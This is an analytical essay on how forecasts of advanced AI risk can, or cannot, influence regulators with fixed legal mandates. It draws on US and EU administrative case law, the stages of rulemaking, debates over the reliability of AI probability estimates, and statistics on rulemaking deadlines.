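# How Forecasts of Advanced AI Risk Influence Regulators with Fixed Legal Mandates

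## Forecasts, mandates and what counts as influence

Forecasts of advanced AI are estimates of when general-purpose AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as matching human experts in most work, and of what might go wrong when they do. "Advanced AI" covers today's most capable systems and more capable future ones. Researchers, companies, forecasting platforms and governments produce these forecasts, and many forecasters hope that officials will act on them.

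Many of those officials work for regulators (or agencies), which are public bodies that make or enforce rules under powers given to them by a legislature. A regulator cannot respond to a forecast as freely as a minister or a legislator can, because a statute sets its mandate, meaning the subjects it may deal with, its purposes and powers, and the criteria for its decisions. The statute often also sets dates by which the regulator must act. An official could fully believe a forecast and still have no lawful way to act on it. So whether forecasts change what regulators do, and under what conditions, is a separate question from whether the forecasts are good. Few researchers have directly studied how AI forecasts affect regulators. Most of the evidence comes from related subjects and consists of court rulings, statistics on rulemaking, experiments on officials and the history of earlier technologies.

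### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight

A forecast gives the likelihood or timing of an event, usually as a number. A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. Foresight is the wider practice of organised work on possible futures to inform decisions, whether through forecasts, scenarios, expert panels or horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change).

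Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean roughly systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A regulator is likely to meet five kinds of forecast or scenario:

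- Expert surveys. AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put a 50 percent chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047 (the median answer). A similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060.
- Prediction markets and other crowd forecasts. On the platform Metaculus the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.
- Compute trends, which extrapolate the growth of the computing power available for training AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared that growth with estimates of the brain's computing capacity and arrived at a median of about 2050. Analysts who put newer data into such models get dates around 2030.
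- Narrative scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five storylines for policymakers, from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings.
- Government scenario sets. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the British government's science office, describes five futures against which officials can test policies, and its authors stress that these are not predictions.

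The dates in this list are not comparable. In the 2023 survey the researchers also asked about the full automation of labour, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to differences in definition like this one. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside a company, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects society. The distinction matters to regulators because a body with powers over products on sale may have nothing to do until deployment, however early the capability arrives.

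They also offer a reason why decisionmakers have tended to underuse forecasts. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular measure would change that chance. I expect this to be a bigger problem for a regulator that has to justify a rule by what the rule will achieve.

### What a statute fixes

US rulemaking is a convenient example because officials publish step-by-step guides to it. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), Congress usually gives an agency general authority over certain activities when it creates the agency, and sometimes adds a law directing the agency to solve a particular problem. The agency must not exceed that authority. Under the US Department of Agriculture's *Rulemaking Process*, staff must establish that the original legislation authorises a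 rule before they begin work on it.

A statute might empower an agency to set safety standards for medical devices where the benefits justify the costs, and order it to issue the first standard within two years. A forecast that AI agents will soon be able to disrupt the electricity grid would fall outside this agency's mandate, even if the forecast is right. A forecast that diagnostic software will soon retrain itself inside hospitals would fall within it, but the agency would still have to show that the benefits of a standard justify the costs. The two-year deadline would apply whether the agency's staff think the harm will arrive sooner or expect the standard to be obsolete by the time it is issued. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that courts can compel an agency to take action that it has unlawfully withheld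 or unreasonably delayed.

The agency has discretion over what the statute leaves open: its priorities, how it reads unclear terms, where it sets a threshold and whom it inspects. More precise wording from Congress leaves it less discretion. According to the Office of the Federal Register, Congress gives precise instructions less often than it leaves an agency to survey its own area of responsibility and decide which issues come first. Legislatures can also allow for later changes. In EU law, a delegated act lets the European Commission amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law, as far as that law allows. Some laws require a planned review, in which the rules are re-examined at set times in light of new knowledge.

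### Where a forecast can enter a rulemaking

Rulemaking is the procedure by which a regulator proposes, consults on and adopts binding rules. It starts with the regulatory agenda, the set of rules and inquiries the agency is working on or has announced. American agencies publish theirs each spring and fall. The Office's list of common reasons for adding a rule includes new technologies, new data, accidents, petitions, lawsuits, presidential directives and studies by agency staff. The list does not mention forecasts, though one could come in as new data, or inside a petition or a staff study. At this stage, a forecast could affect whether the agency takes up the subject at all. Adding a rule may be difficult because President Trump has introduced a "ten-for-one rule", under which an agency must find ten existing rules to repeal for each new one.

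The agency then gathers information through informal conversations or an advance notice that invites the public to help shape a proposal. A forecast can change what the agency asks at this stage. Staff who expect AI agents to work unsupervised within three years will ask companies different questions than staff who expect better chatbots.

The agency next drafts the proposed rule and sets out its supporting data and legal basis. Definitions and thresholds are still open, so a forecast might lead the drafters to cover systems that nobody sells yet, if the statute allows it. The agency must also assess the costs and benefits of economically significant rules. A numerical forecast probably fits best in this assessment, since analysts need some estimate of what would happen without the rule. A scenario without a probability is much harder to include in the calculation. The White House's Office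 of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before the agency publishes the proposal, and again before it publishes the final version.

The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, and sometimes 180 or more if the rule is complex. Forecasters can submit their work as comments. The agency must base its reasoning on the rulemaking record, which consists of the comments, data, expert opinions and facts it has collected. It cannot decide by counting comments for and against. A persuasive forecast in the record could lead the agency to amend the rule, drop it or, if the change is large, publish a supplemental proposal.

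In the final rule, the agency responds to the major criticisms and sets the dates when duties begin. A forecast could lead the agency to set those dates earlier or later. People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. Judges may set the rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority or skipped a required procedure, and they examine any forecast the agency relied on as part of that review.

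Forecasts have more room to influence enforcement. Officials write guidance, which needs no public consultation but cannot impose new requirements, and they choose which companies to examine first. A forecast could change that choice within days, with little public trace. Later the agency may review the rule because a law requires it, someone petitions for it, or its own experts think the rule is outdated. A forecast could make that review happen sooner, but any resulting amendment has to go through notice and comment again.

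### Three uses of evidence, and the pull of events

Officials can respond to a forecast in different ways. The standard starting point for classifying these is Carol Weiss's work on how American officials used social research. Her 1979 paper set out seven meanings of "use", which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later writers often work with three, which *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) defines. Instrumental use means that officials apply the research directly to a decision, as when an agency lowers a reporting threshold because of a forecast. Conceptual use means that the research changes how they understand a problem. For example, they might come to see an AI model as something that keeps changing after its release. Symbolic use means that they cite the research to support a position they already hold for other reasons.

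Weiss thought instrumental use was rare because it requires an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue whose resolution depends on information. The findings must be clear, arrive while those people are working on the decision, and not conflict with strong political interests. AI forecasts are far from clear, because their medians lie decades apart. But a fixed mandate supplies some of these conditions. A regulator with a statutory deadline offers forecasters more than most legislatures can, because it has a defined decision, a responsible body and a known date.

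Research is sometimes used directly. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the example of census results, which determine by formula how many seats each state has in Congress. But it calls such cases exceptions, and cites an estimate that evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2 percent of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in 2011. It also warns that the categories of use blur in practice, since officials can seldom say exactly how they used a piece of research. Schrefler's *The Usage of Scientific Knowledge by Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2010) points out that an agency may also use expertise to gain legitimacy or to improve its standing with the politicians who oversee it. This symbolic use still has value, because once an agency argues from evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore evidence.

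Forecasts also have to compete with accidents for officials' attention. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws official attention to a problem. As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) recounts, Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or group, or reveal possible harm to it, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, a classic case, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which ones will have this effect. School shootings in the United States, for example, draw intense attention but seldom change policy.

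A forecast has almost none of these features. It resembles what Kingdon called an indicator, a measure of a problem as it grows, and indicators often fail to get attention without a push. An accident can provide that push. Officials may return to a neglected forecast the week after one, and it is then very hard to tell whether the forecast or the accident influenced the regulator.

### Telling influence from coincidence

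A forecast can have five levels of effect, and each leaves evidence in different places, so it helps to specify what the forecast is supposed to have changed.

| Level | What changes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials start to discuss the risk | Speeches, minutes, hearings |
| Regulatory agenda | The regulator opens an inquiry or plans a rule | Published agendas, advance notices |
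| Content | A measure gains a different scope, threshold or duty | Successive drafts and the final text |
| Timing | The regulator acts earlier or later, or moves a compliance date | Planned dates against actual ones |
| Statute | The legislature changes the law itself | Bills, committee reports, amendments |

Researchers who study advocacy have long ordered its effects in a similar way. BetterEvaluation's *Week 21* describes a sequence by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink that runs from agenda setting, through states' positions and procedures, to concrete policy and behaviour. An effect on attention does not imply an effect further down the table, but people often infer one from the other when they make claims about the influence of AI forecasts.

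A convincing claim that a forecast influenced a regulator should show that the forecast came before the decision, that the official record cites it, and that the measure differs from what the regulator had planned. It should also show that rival causes, such as an incident, lobbying, an election or a court order, do not explain the change. This is the reasoning used in process tracing, a method for establishing causes within a single case. In James Mahoney's account, which BetterEvaluation reproduces, the investigator has to establish that the first event took place, that the outcome followed, and that the event caused the outcome. The third step is hard because, according to BetterEvaluation, evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out the others is rarely available.

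In a hypothetical case, Congress requires an agency to decide by June 2027 how quickly hospitals must report serious failures of diagnostic AI. In January, the agency proposes 72 hours. In March, a research group publishes a scenario in which faulty software spreads through hospitals in two days. The agency issues its final rule in June and cites the scenario in the preamble. Although the scenario came out before the final rule, the agency keeps the 72-hour limit it had already proposed and issues the rule when Congress had already required it.

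Suppose instead that the final rule requires a report within 24 hours, but that in April a hospital's software misread several hundred scans and patient groups then lobbied for faster reporting. The 24-hour deadline is stronger evidence that the scenario had influence, but the lobbying could also explain it. To credit the scenario, an investigator would want something like a staff memo from late March that recommends 24 hours and gives the scenario as the reason.

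Outsiders seldom see such memos. Newson and colleagues collected 86 policy documents on childhood obesity from the Australian state of New South Wales, and had to request 28 percent of them from the health ministry because they were not public. They did not look for cabinet briefings, which were likely to be confidential. Just under half the documents cited obesity research, most commonly to support an argument or a choice of solution. Newson and colleagues often could not tell whether the research had influenced anything.

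The absence of a citation is also weak evidence that a forecast had no influence. *From Evidence to Impact* (2026), a study of clinical guidelines for diabetes, found many "token" citations, where the guideline cites a paper but does not discuss it, and many "hidden" ones, where the text draws on research without formally citing it. The hidden ones were associated with greater impact on patients and caregivers. Requiring a citation therefore screens out many false claims of influence but also misses some real ones, especially where a forecast has changed how officials think.

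The statute level needs separate treatment because there the forecast influences someone other than the regulator. Congress can widen or narrow an agency's authority, order it to issue a rule, or forbid it to spend money on one. The president can steer it through directives and the review of draft rules. If a forecast persuades legislators to pass a new law, the regulator's conduct will change even if nobody who works there has read the forecast. Forecasters may reasonably count that as success, perhaps a bigger one than persuading the regulator, but it is not evidence that a regulator with a fixed mandate responds to forecasts. The European Commission both proposes laws and enforces some of them, so any account of its response to a forecast has to identify which power it was using.

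## What the law lets an agency do with an uncertain prediction

When someone challenges a rule that rests on a prediction, American judges ask whether the statute lets the agency act on that kind of risk, and whether the agency had good enough reason to believe the prediction. Courts have often been lenient about the agency's reasons since the 1970s, but in recent years the Supreme Court has become much stricter about the statute. An agency may therefore be safer in court with a rough forecast and clear authority than with an excellent forecast and doubtful authority.

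### Acting before there is proof of harm

The leading case on early action concerned leaded gasoline. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline gradually over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Nobody seriously disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, or that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, paint and dust, so researchers could not isolate the harm from exhaust. Manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

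The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air pollution rules, decided *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 1976. Five of its nine judges held that a statute about danger must let the agency act before harm occurs, reasoning that a hurricane can endanger a town that then comes through unharmed. They also refused to set a minimum probability. Because danger combines probability with severity, a small chance of a great harm can justify a rule just as a large chance of a smaller harm can. They relied partly on *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which another appeals court let the government stop a company from dumping asbestos-like waste in Lake Superior. The evidence was an unproved medical theory that drinking the water could cause cancer. Because the risk was somewhat remote, that court gave the company a reasonable time to stop.

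*Ethyl* is useful to forecasters because the judges described what an agency may rely on. The EPA could draw conclusions from trends, preliminary data and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The court expects findings when a rule depends on checkable facts, but accepts adequate reasons and explanations when the rule depends on predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge.

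Much depended on the statute's wording, though. Under another section of the same Act, the EPA could list a pollutant only if it "has an adverse effect" on health, and the D.C. Circuit read this as requiring actual harm. The EPA could therefore have had enough evidence to act under one section but not the other. Congress adopted the precautionary reading in 1977, when it amended several sections to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare.

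### How large the risk must be

The Supreme Court demanded more in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the *Benzene* case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had lowered the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe, and did not show that exposure at the old limit was dangerous. The statute provides for standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make workplaces safe. Four justices read this to mean that the agency must first find that existing conditions pose a significant risk that the new standard would reduce. A fifth justice voted to strike down the limit because he thought Congress had delegated too much power.

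The four justices said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be a significant risk. A reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapour significant. The justices also required the agency to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists, although the harm itself can be less likely than that. For example, a 10 percent chance of disaster could count as significant, but the agency would have to show that the chance is probably about that large. It may make cautious assumptions in doing so if reputable scientists support them.

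The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful, although nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). It held that judges should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. It also gave weight to the Commission's open discussion of the uncertainty and to the narrow purpose of the assumption, which was one entry in a table where other entries were deliberately pessimistic.

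Courts defer to an agency's prediction whether or not it predicts harm, so a regulator that considered a forecast of AI catastrophe, found it implausible and explained why could expect as much deference as one that believed it. An agency's claim to deference is strongest where it has its own expertise, and weaker if it has few AI specialists and adopts an outside group's estimate.

### Authority comes first

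All of this assumes that the agency is deciding the question its statute assigns to it. In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, arguing that it had no authority over climate change and that regulation would be unwise while the science was evolving. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard analysis (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey 2026), sets out the Court's reasoning. The Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant is broad enough to include greenhouse gases. The EPA could decline to act only if it determined that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do. Its preference for other policies was irrelevant, because the statute required only a scientific judgment about danger. Uncertainty would justify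 not deciding only if it was so deep that the EPA could not form a reasoned judgment.

Under a statute like this, a forecast in a petition can force an unwilling agency to respond. The agency may dismiss the forecast because it is unconvincing, but not because a rule would be inconvenient.

The Court also said that the legislators who wrote the vehicle section may not have foreseen global warming, but they chose broad language so that new science would not make the Act obsolete. An agency that wanted to apply an old safety statute to AI would cite that passage.

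Opponents of a rule based on a forecast of AI risk would cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The EPA had written a plan to move electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power, and projected that coal's share would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. The Supreme Court held that Congress must clearly authorise a decision of such economic and political significance, and that a little-used section of the Clean Air Act on the "best system of emission reduction" did not do so. The Court did not dispute the climate science. This requirement, known as the major questions doctrine, is a problem for forecasters because a forecast of catastrophe tends to justify sweeping measures, and judges are more likely to demand clear authorisation for those.

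*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, according to a summary by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026). This weakens part of *Ethyl*, where the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation, although they also wrote that they thought it correct. *Ethyl*'s leniency about predictions is less affected, because *Loper Bright* kept the deferential review of an agency's factual and policy judgments. The ruling also still allows statutes to expressly give an agency discretion, for example to set "appropriate" standards. A health regulator would therefore get little deference on whether "medical device" includes a general-purpose AI model, but much more on whether a particular device is dangerous.

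### Precaution in EU law

The EU treaties commit environmental policy to the precautionary principle, under which public bodies may take protective measures before the science is certain. European courts have extended the principle to public health. The standard account of its limits is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. The Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed to speed growth, because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

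The court ruled against Pfizer. It held that an institution cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk that rests on conjecture, but need not wait for conclusive evidence if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk. Scientists assess how large the risk is, and political institutions decide how much risk society should accept. An institution may reject its scientific advisers' opinion if it gives reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

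An American agency can take precautions only as far as its statute allows, while EU institutions apply the precautionary principle to every health or environmental measure. But the principle gives them no new powers. The Council could ban the feed additive virginiamycin because legislation already provided for withdrawing such additives. The European Commission would likewise need a specific power, such as its power to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act, before it could use a forecast to support a measure.

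### The endangerment finding

After *Massachusetts*, the EPA concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases from new vehicles contribute to pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for all its later greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. On February 12, 2026, the agency withdrew the finding and repealed the standards because it had changed its reading of its authority, not because climate projections had changed.

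In its final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the EPA now interprets "air pollution" in the vehicle section as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It adds that, under *West Virginia*, Congress would have had to clearly authorise climate standards. The earlier proposal also included a scientific ground for repeal. The EPA dropped it from the final rule, reasoning that if it has no authority over climate change under this section, it cannot resolve the scientific dispute there either. On that reading, even accurate projections of climate damage are legally irrelevant.

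The EPA did, however, use climate projections to estimate what would happen if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, assuming for this calculation that the models were valid. Compared with the baseline, the world would be about 0.013 °C cooler by 2050 and 0.037 °C cooler by 2100, when sea level would be 1.4 centimetres lower. The EPA pointed out that measured global temperature had varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025, and concluded that its standards were futile.

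Kranz and colleagues object that EPA says it is leaving the science aside but still relies on a scientific conclusion, that the emissions are too small to matter. The *Massachusetts* court had called American vehicle emissions a "meaningful contribution" and observed that agencies reduce massive problems gradually. EPA replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that *Massachusetts* never required it to find endangerment, and that *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright* have since changed the law. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, so the two uses of the models do not strictly contradict each other. But they put a burden on forecasters, because a projection that the world faces a serious danger does not establish that one agency's rule would reduce it. AI companies could make the futility argument against any national rule on a risk that also comes from models developed abroad.

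Seventeen health and environmental groups sued the EPA in the D.C. Circuit on February 18, and 24 states followed in March. Much of the dispute since then has concerned when the EPA produced its projections. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, petitioners asked the agency in April to reconsider because it had done technical analyses after public comment closed. In July, many of them asked the court to pause the case on similar grounds. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post hostile to the petitioners, reprints their core complaint, which is that the proposal relied on a draft report by a group of climate sceptics and the final rule replaced it with a new analysis whose methods and data the public had not seen. The EPA says that commenters submitted climate modelling and that its own work confirmed it.

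*GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson 2026) reports that the court had not reached a final decision by December 8, 2026, so the new reading remains untested. The procedural dispute already matters for forecasters because a model introduced after the comment period may give opponents a ground for overturning the rule, even if it is the best evidence available.

### One forecast under three statutes

Suppose a respected group of forecasters gives a 10 percent chance that, within five years, attackers will kill at least 1,000 Americans with essential help from AI. If the risk is constant, that is about 2.1 percent a year. If we assume the attackers would kill exactly 1,000 people, the expected toll over the five years is 100 deaths. The forecast reaches three agencies that operate under different statutes.

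**A "may endanger" statute.** The first agency can restrict AI services that "may endanger public safety". Under *Ethyl*, it could act on a 10 percent chance of harm, and probably on a much lower one, because the harm would be so severe. It could require developers to test whether their models help with weapons, block dangerous requests and report attempted misuse. Phasing in these duties would make them easier to defend, as it did for the limits on lead in gasoline. An immediate ban on a whole class of models would need much stronger support.

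A court would look for tests of how much models help a novice, evidence on the obstacles that remain, such as obtaining materials, and an explanation of how the forecasters got from that evidence to 10 percent. It would also ask why the agency rejected lower estimates. Developers would argue that attackers can learn the same things from textbooks and websites, so nobody can isolate AI's contribution. The manufacturers in *Ethyl* made a similar argument about lead from food and paint, and lost. Under the EPA's 2026 reading, by contrast, a regulated source must itself contribute sufficiently to the danger. If the D.C. Circuit accepts that reading, developers will probably rely on it.

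**A "significant risk" statute.** The second agency can issue standards "reasonably necessary to reduce a significant risk" to the public. It must find that the risk is significant and that its standard would reduce it. The first finding depends a good deal on how the agency measures the risk. A one-in-ten chance of a thousand deaths, or 100 expected deaths, looks significant to almost anyone as a risk to the country. Spread over 340 million people, it is a risk of about one in 3.4 million per person, which lies between the two reference points in *Benzene* but far below one in a thousand. *Benzene* concerned workers who breathed the same substance every day, so it gives little guidance on which measure suits a single large attack. The agency would have to justify its choice of measure from the purpose of its statute.

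Disagreement among forecasts is a bigger problem here than under the first statute. If credible estimates run from 0.1 to 20 percent, the agency has to explain why the true figure probably lies above whatever level of risk it treats as significant. It also has to forecast what its standard would achieve. If compulsory screening would lower the chance of an attack from 10 to 8 percent, it would prevent 20 expected deaths. A court would want to know where the 8 percent came from, and the original forecast doesn't estimate the effect of screening.

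**A statute silent on AI.** The third agency regulates security at chemical plants under a law that does not mention AI. It could still require plants to prepare for intruders who use AI to plan a break-in, because its mandate covers plant security whatever tools the intruders use. A court reviewing that rule would ask ordinary questions about evidence and cost. If the agency tried to license AI models, the court would first ask whether a law on chemical plants, on its best reading, covers software companies. It would almost certainly answer no, without considering the forecast. The agency could still publish guidance, warn other departments and ask Congress for new powers. An express prohibition limits an agency more than silence does, as in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), where the D.C. Circuit struck down a registration rule for hobby drones because Congress had barred new rules on model aircraft.

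### Are AI forecasts good enough for an official record?

The first two agencies would have to defend the 10 percent. The best-known case against such numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the principle that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on such a probability must therefore be able to explain where the number comes from.

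They see only three possible sources for an estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and a count of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and expert forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. An AI expert at the 75th percentile gave 12 percent, at least a hundred times the figure of an expert forecaster at the 25th percentile.

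A forecaster could exaggerate tail risks a thousandfold and keep an excellent track record, so a good record is a poor reason to trust someone's forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. Two people forecast many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so greatly overstates the rarest risks. Their scores are almost identical, because they disagree only about events with a probability below 1 percent, and by at most one percentage point. Telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

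Officials may also misread the number they receive. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is roughly a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic.

A product manager at Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can check who is regularly right, and that they work well alongside scenarios. This defends some forecasts better than others. The tail-risk problem hardly affects the 10 percent in the example above, because forecasters make many predictions near 10 percent, and a few hundred are enough to see whether about a tenth of them come true. The lack of comparable events is a more serious problem. There are records of terrorist attacks, but few of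 attacks that depended on AI. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the later technology people are worried about.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also inconsistent, because their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is itself a prediction about unprecedented events. They ask for more than the courts do. In *Ethyl*, the judges accepted conflicting and inconclusive evidence as long as the agency reasoned from it rationally. The lead rule might well have failed if the evidence had needed to convince every reasonable person. The part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that applies in court is the demand for an explanation. An extinction probability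 given without any account of how it was reached closely resembles what *Ethyl* called a wild guess.

Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 review for RAND, are nearly as critical of the state of forecasting. No AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so nobody's calibration can be checked against them. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. Much of the literature consists of blog posts, forum discussions and reports that nobody has independently validated. Between two expert surveys a year apart, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data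 still disagree widely.

An agency that cited the earlier survey in its proposed rule and the later one in its final rule would have to explain why the forecast had shifted by half a century. It would also do better to cite the surveys than the review, because language models drafted most of the review and the RAND team reports having to correct invented and misattributed citations.

Sarma and colleagues still recommend that governments use forecasts, but to structure scenarios rather than to provide point estimates. They want officials to prepare for short AI timelines as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on the probability. They also recommend triggers for reassessment. Officials would revise any plan that assumes slow progress if, for example, AI systems completed software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automated more than half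 of AI research. The paper also recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate how a risk would change under different policies.

The comparison with defence planning is limited because a rule, unlike a contingency plan, imposes duties on companies that can sue. A regulator can use a scenario with no assigned probability to decide whom to hire or what information to request, but to support a binding duty it has to connect the scenario to evidence and to the criteria in its statute. Conditional forecasts would help most with this. The second agency in the example needs one to show that its standard would work, and the EPA's futility calculation, whatever its merits, was also a conditional forecast.

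These positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check them and learn who forecasts well, and they favour policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates. They worry that milestones are often defined too weakly. Metaculus users gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. The same worry applies to the triggers in the RAND review. A regulator with the necessary authority could write a rule that imposes extra duties once a model passes a specified test, without predicting the date. But it would have to show that passing the test indicates danger, which passing a graduate exam does not.

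## Statistical studies of deadlines and regulatory agendas

Even with clear authority and a forecast it can defend in court, an agency needs staff and time to write a rule. Researchers have measured how American agencies use their staff and time, mostly with data from the Unified Agenda, which combines the agencies' regulatory agendas. These studies indicate how much of an agency's work Congress or a court has already fixed, and how much a statutory deadline changes that work, but none of them measures the effect of a forecast.

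### How rules reach the agenda

Yackee and Yackee (2019) linked federal statutes to the rules that several agencies issued over a forty-year period, and found that only about 40 percent of Congress's authorisations to write rules led to a binding rule. A forecaster who persuades Congress to give an agency a new power therefore cannot assume that the agency will use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that if Congress let the agency choose whether to act, courts dismiss suits over delay, so nobody can force the agency to act by suing.

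Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that statutory deadlines applied to about 8 percent of rulemakings, and that a handful of agencies received the vast majority of them. The share can be much larger at those agencies. According to a post on LexBlog, 25 of the 74 rules on the EPA air office's spring 2018 agenda were there because of a statutory or court deadline. These figures don't separate rules that Congress starts from rules that agencies start, because a statute can order a rule without setting a date, and an agency may itself have asked Congress for the order. Still, a forecast could in principle add a rule to most agencies' agendas without displacing anything the law requires by a certain day, while the EPA's air office has much less room for additions.

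*Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019) examines how agencies respond to outsiders' petitions for new rules, because many people suspect that agencies favor business when choosing what to work on. Petitions might correct that, or might give business another way to shape the agenda. Forecasts could also have either effect, since an AI company can attach a reassuring one to its petition as easily as a safety group can attach an alarming one.

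In Britain, ministers make most detailed rules as statutory instruments under an Act of Parliament. A 2015 study by Shaun Bevan, summarised by the Comparative Agendas Project, compared the subjects of these instruments from 1987 to 2008 with the attention that the public, the government and the EU gave to each subject. The government's agenda and the EU's legislative agenda both had strong effects, though Britain has since left the EU. The correlation cannot show why officials took up a particular rule, but it suggests that a forecast would be more likely to influence British rule writers through the government's programme than by persuading them directly.

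Public alarm about a forecast may have less effect on agencies than on legislators. Earlier research found that Congress's priorities follow the public's quite closely. Carpenter (2025) argues in *Heuristic Agenda Closure in Administrative Government* that this finding needs qualifying because agencies now do more of the governing.

### How much a deadline speeds up a rule

Gersen and O'Connell estimated that a deadline shortens a rulemaking by about 100 days on average, though the effect was fairly modest at many agencies. They also found that agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline. For significant rules, meaning those with large economic or other effects, the average was 508 days.

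The estimated speed-up from deadlines depends on which rules are compared. According to agencies' reports for rules proposed between 1995 and 2008, significant rules with a statutory or court deadline took an average of 487 days from proposal to completion, three weeks less than the 508 days for those without one. For less important rules, the difference was twelve weeks (311 days against 395). These averages exclude rules that agencies abandoned or had not finished, as well as the time before the proposal, when a deadline may make the most difference by getting staff to start at all.

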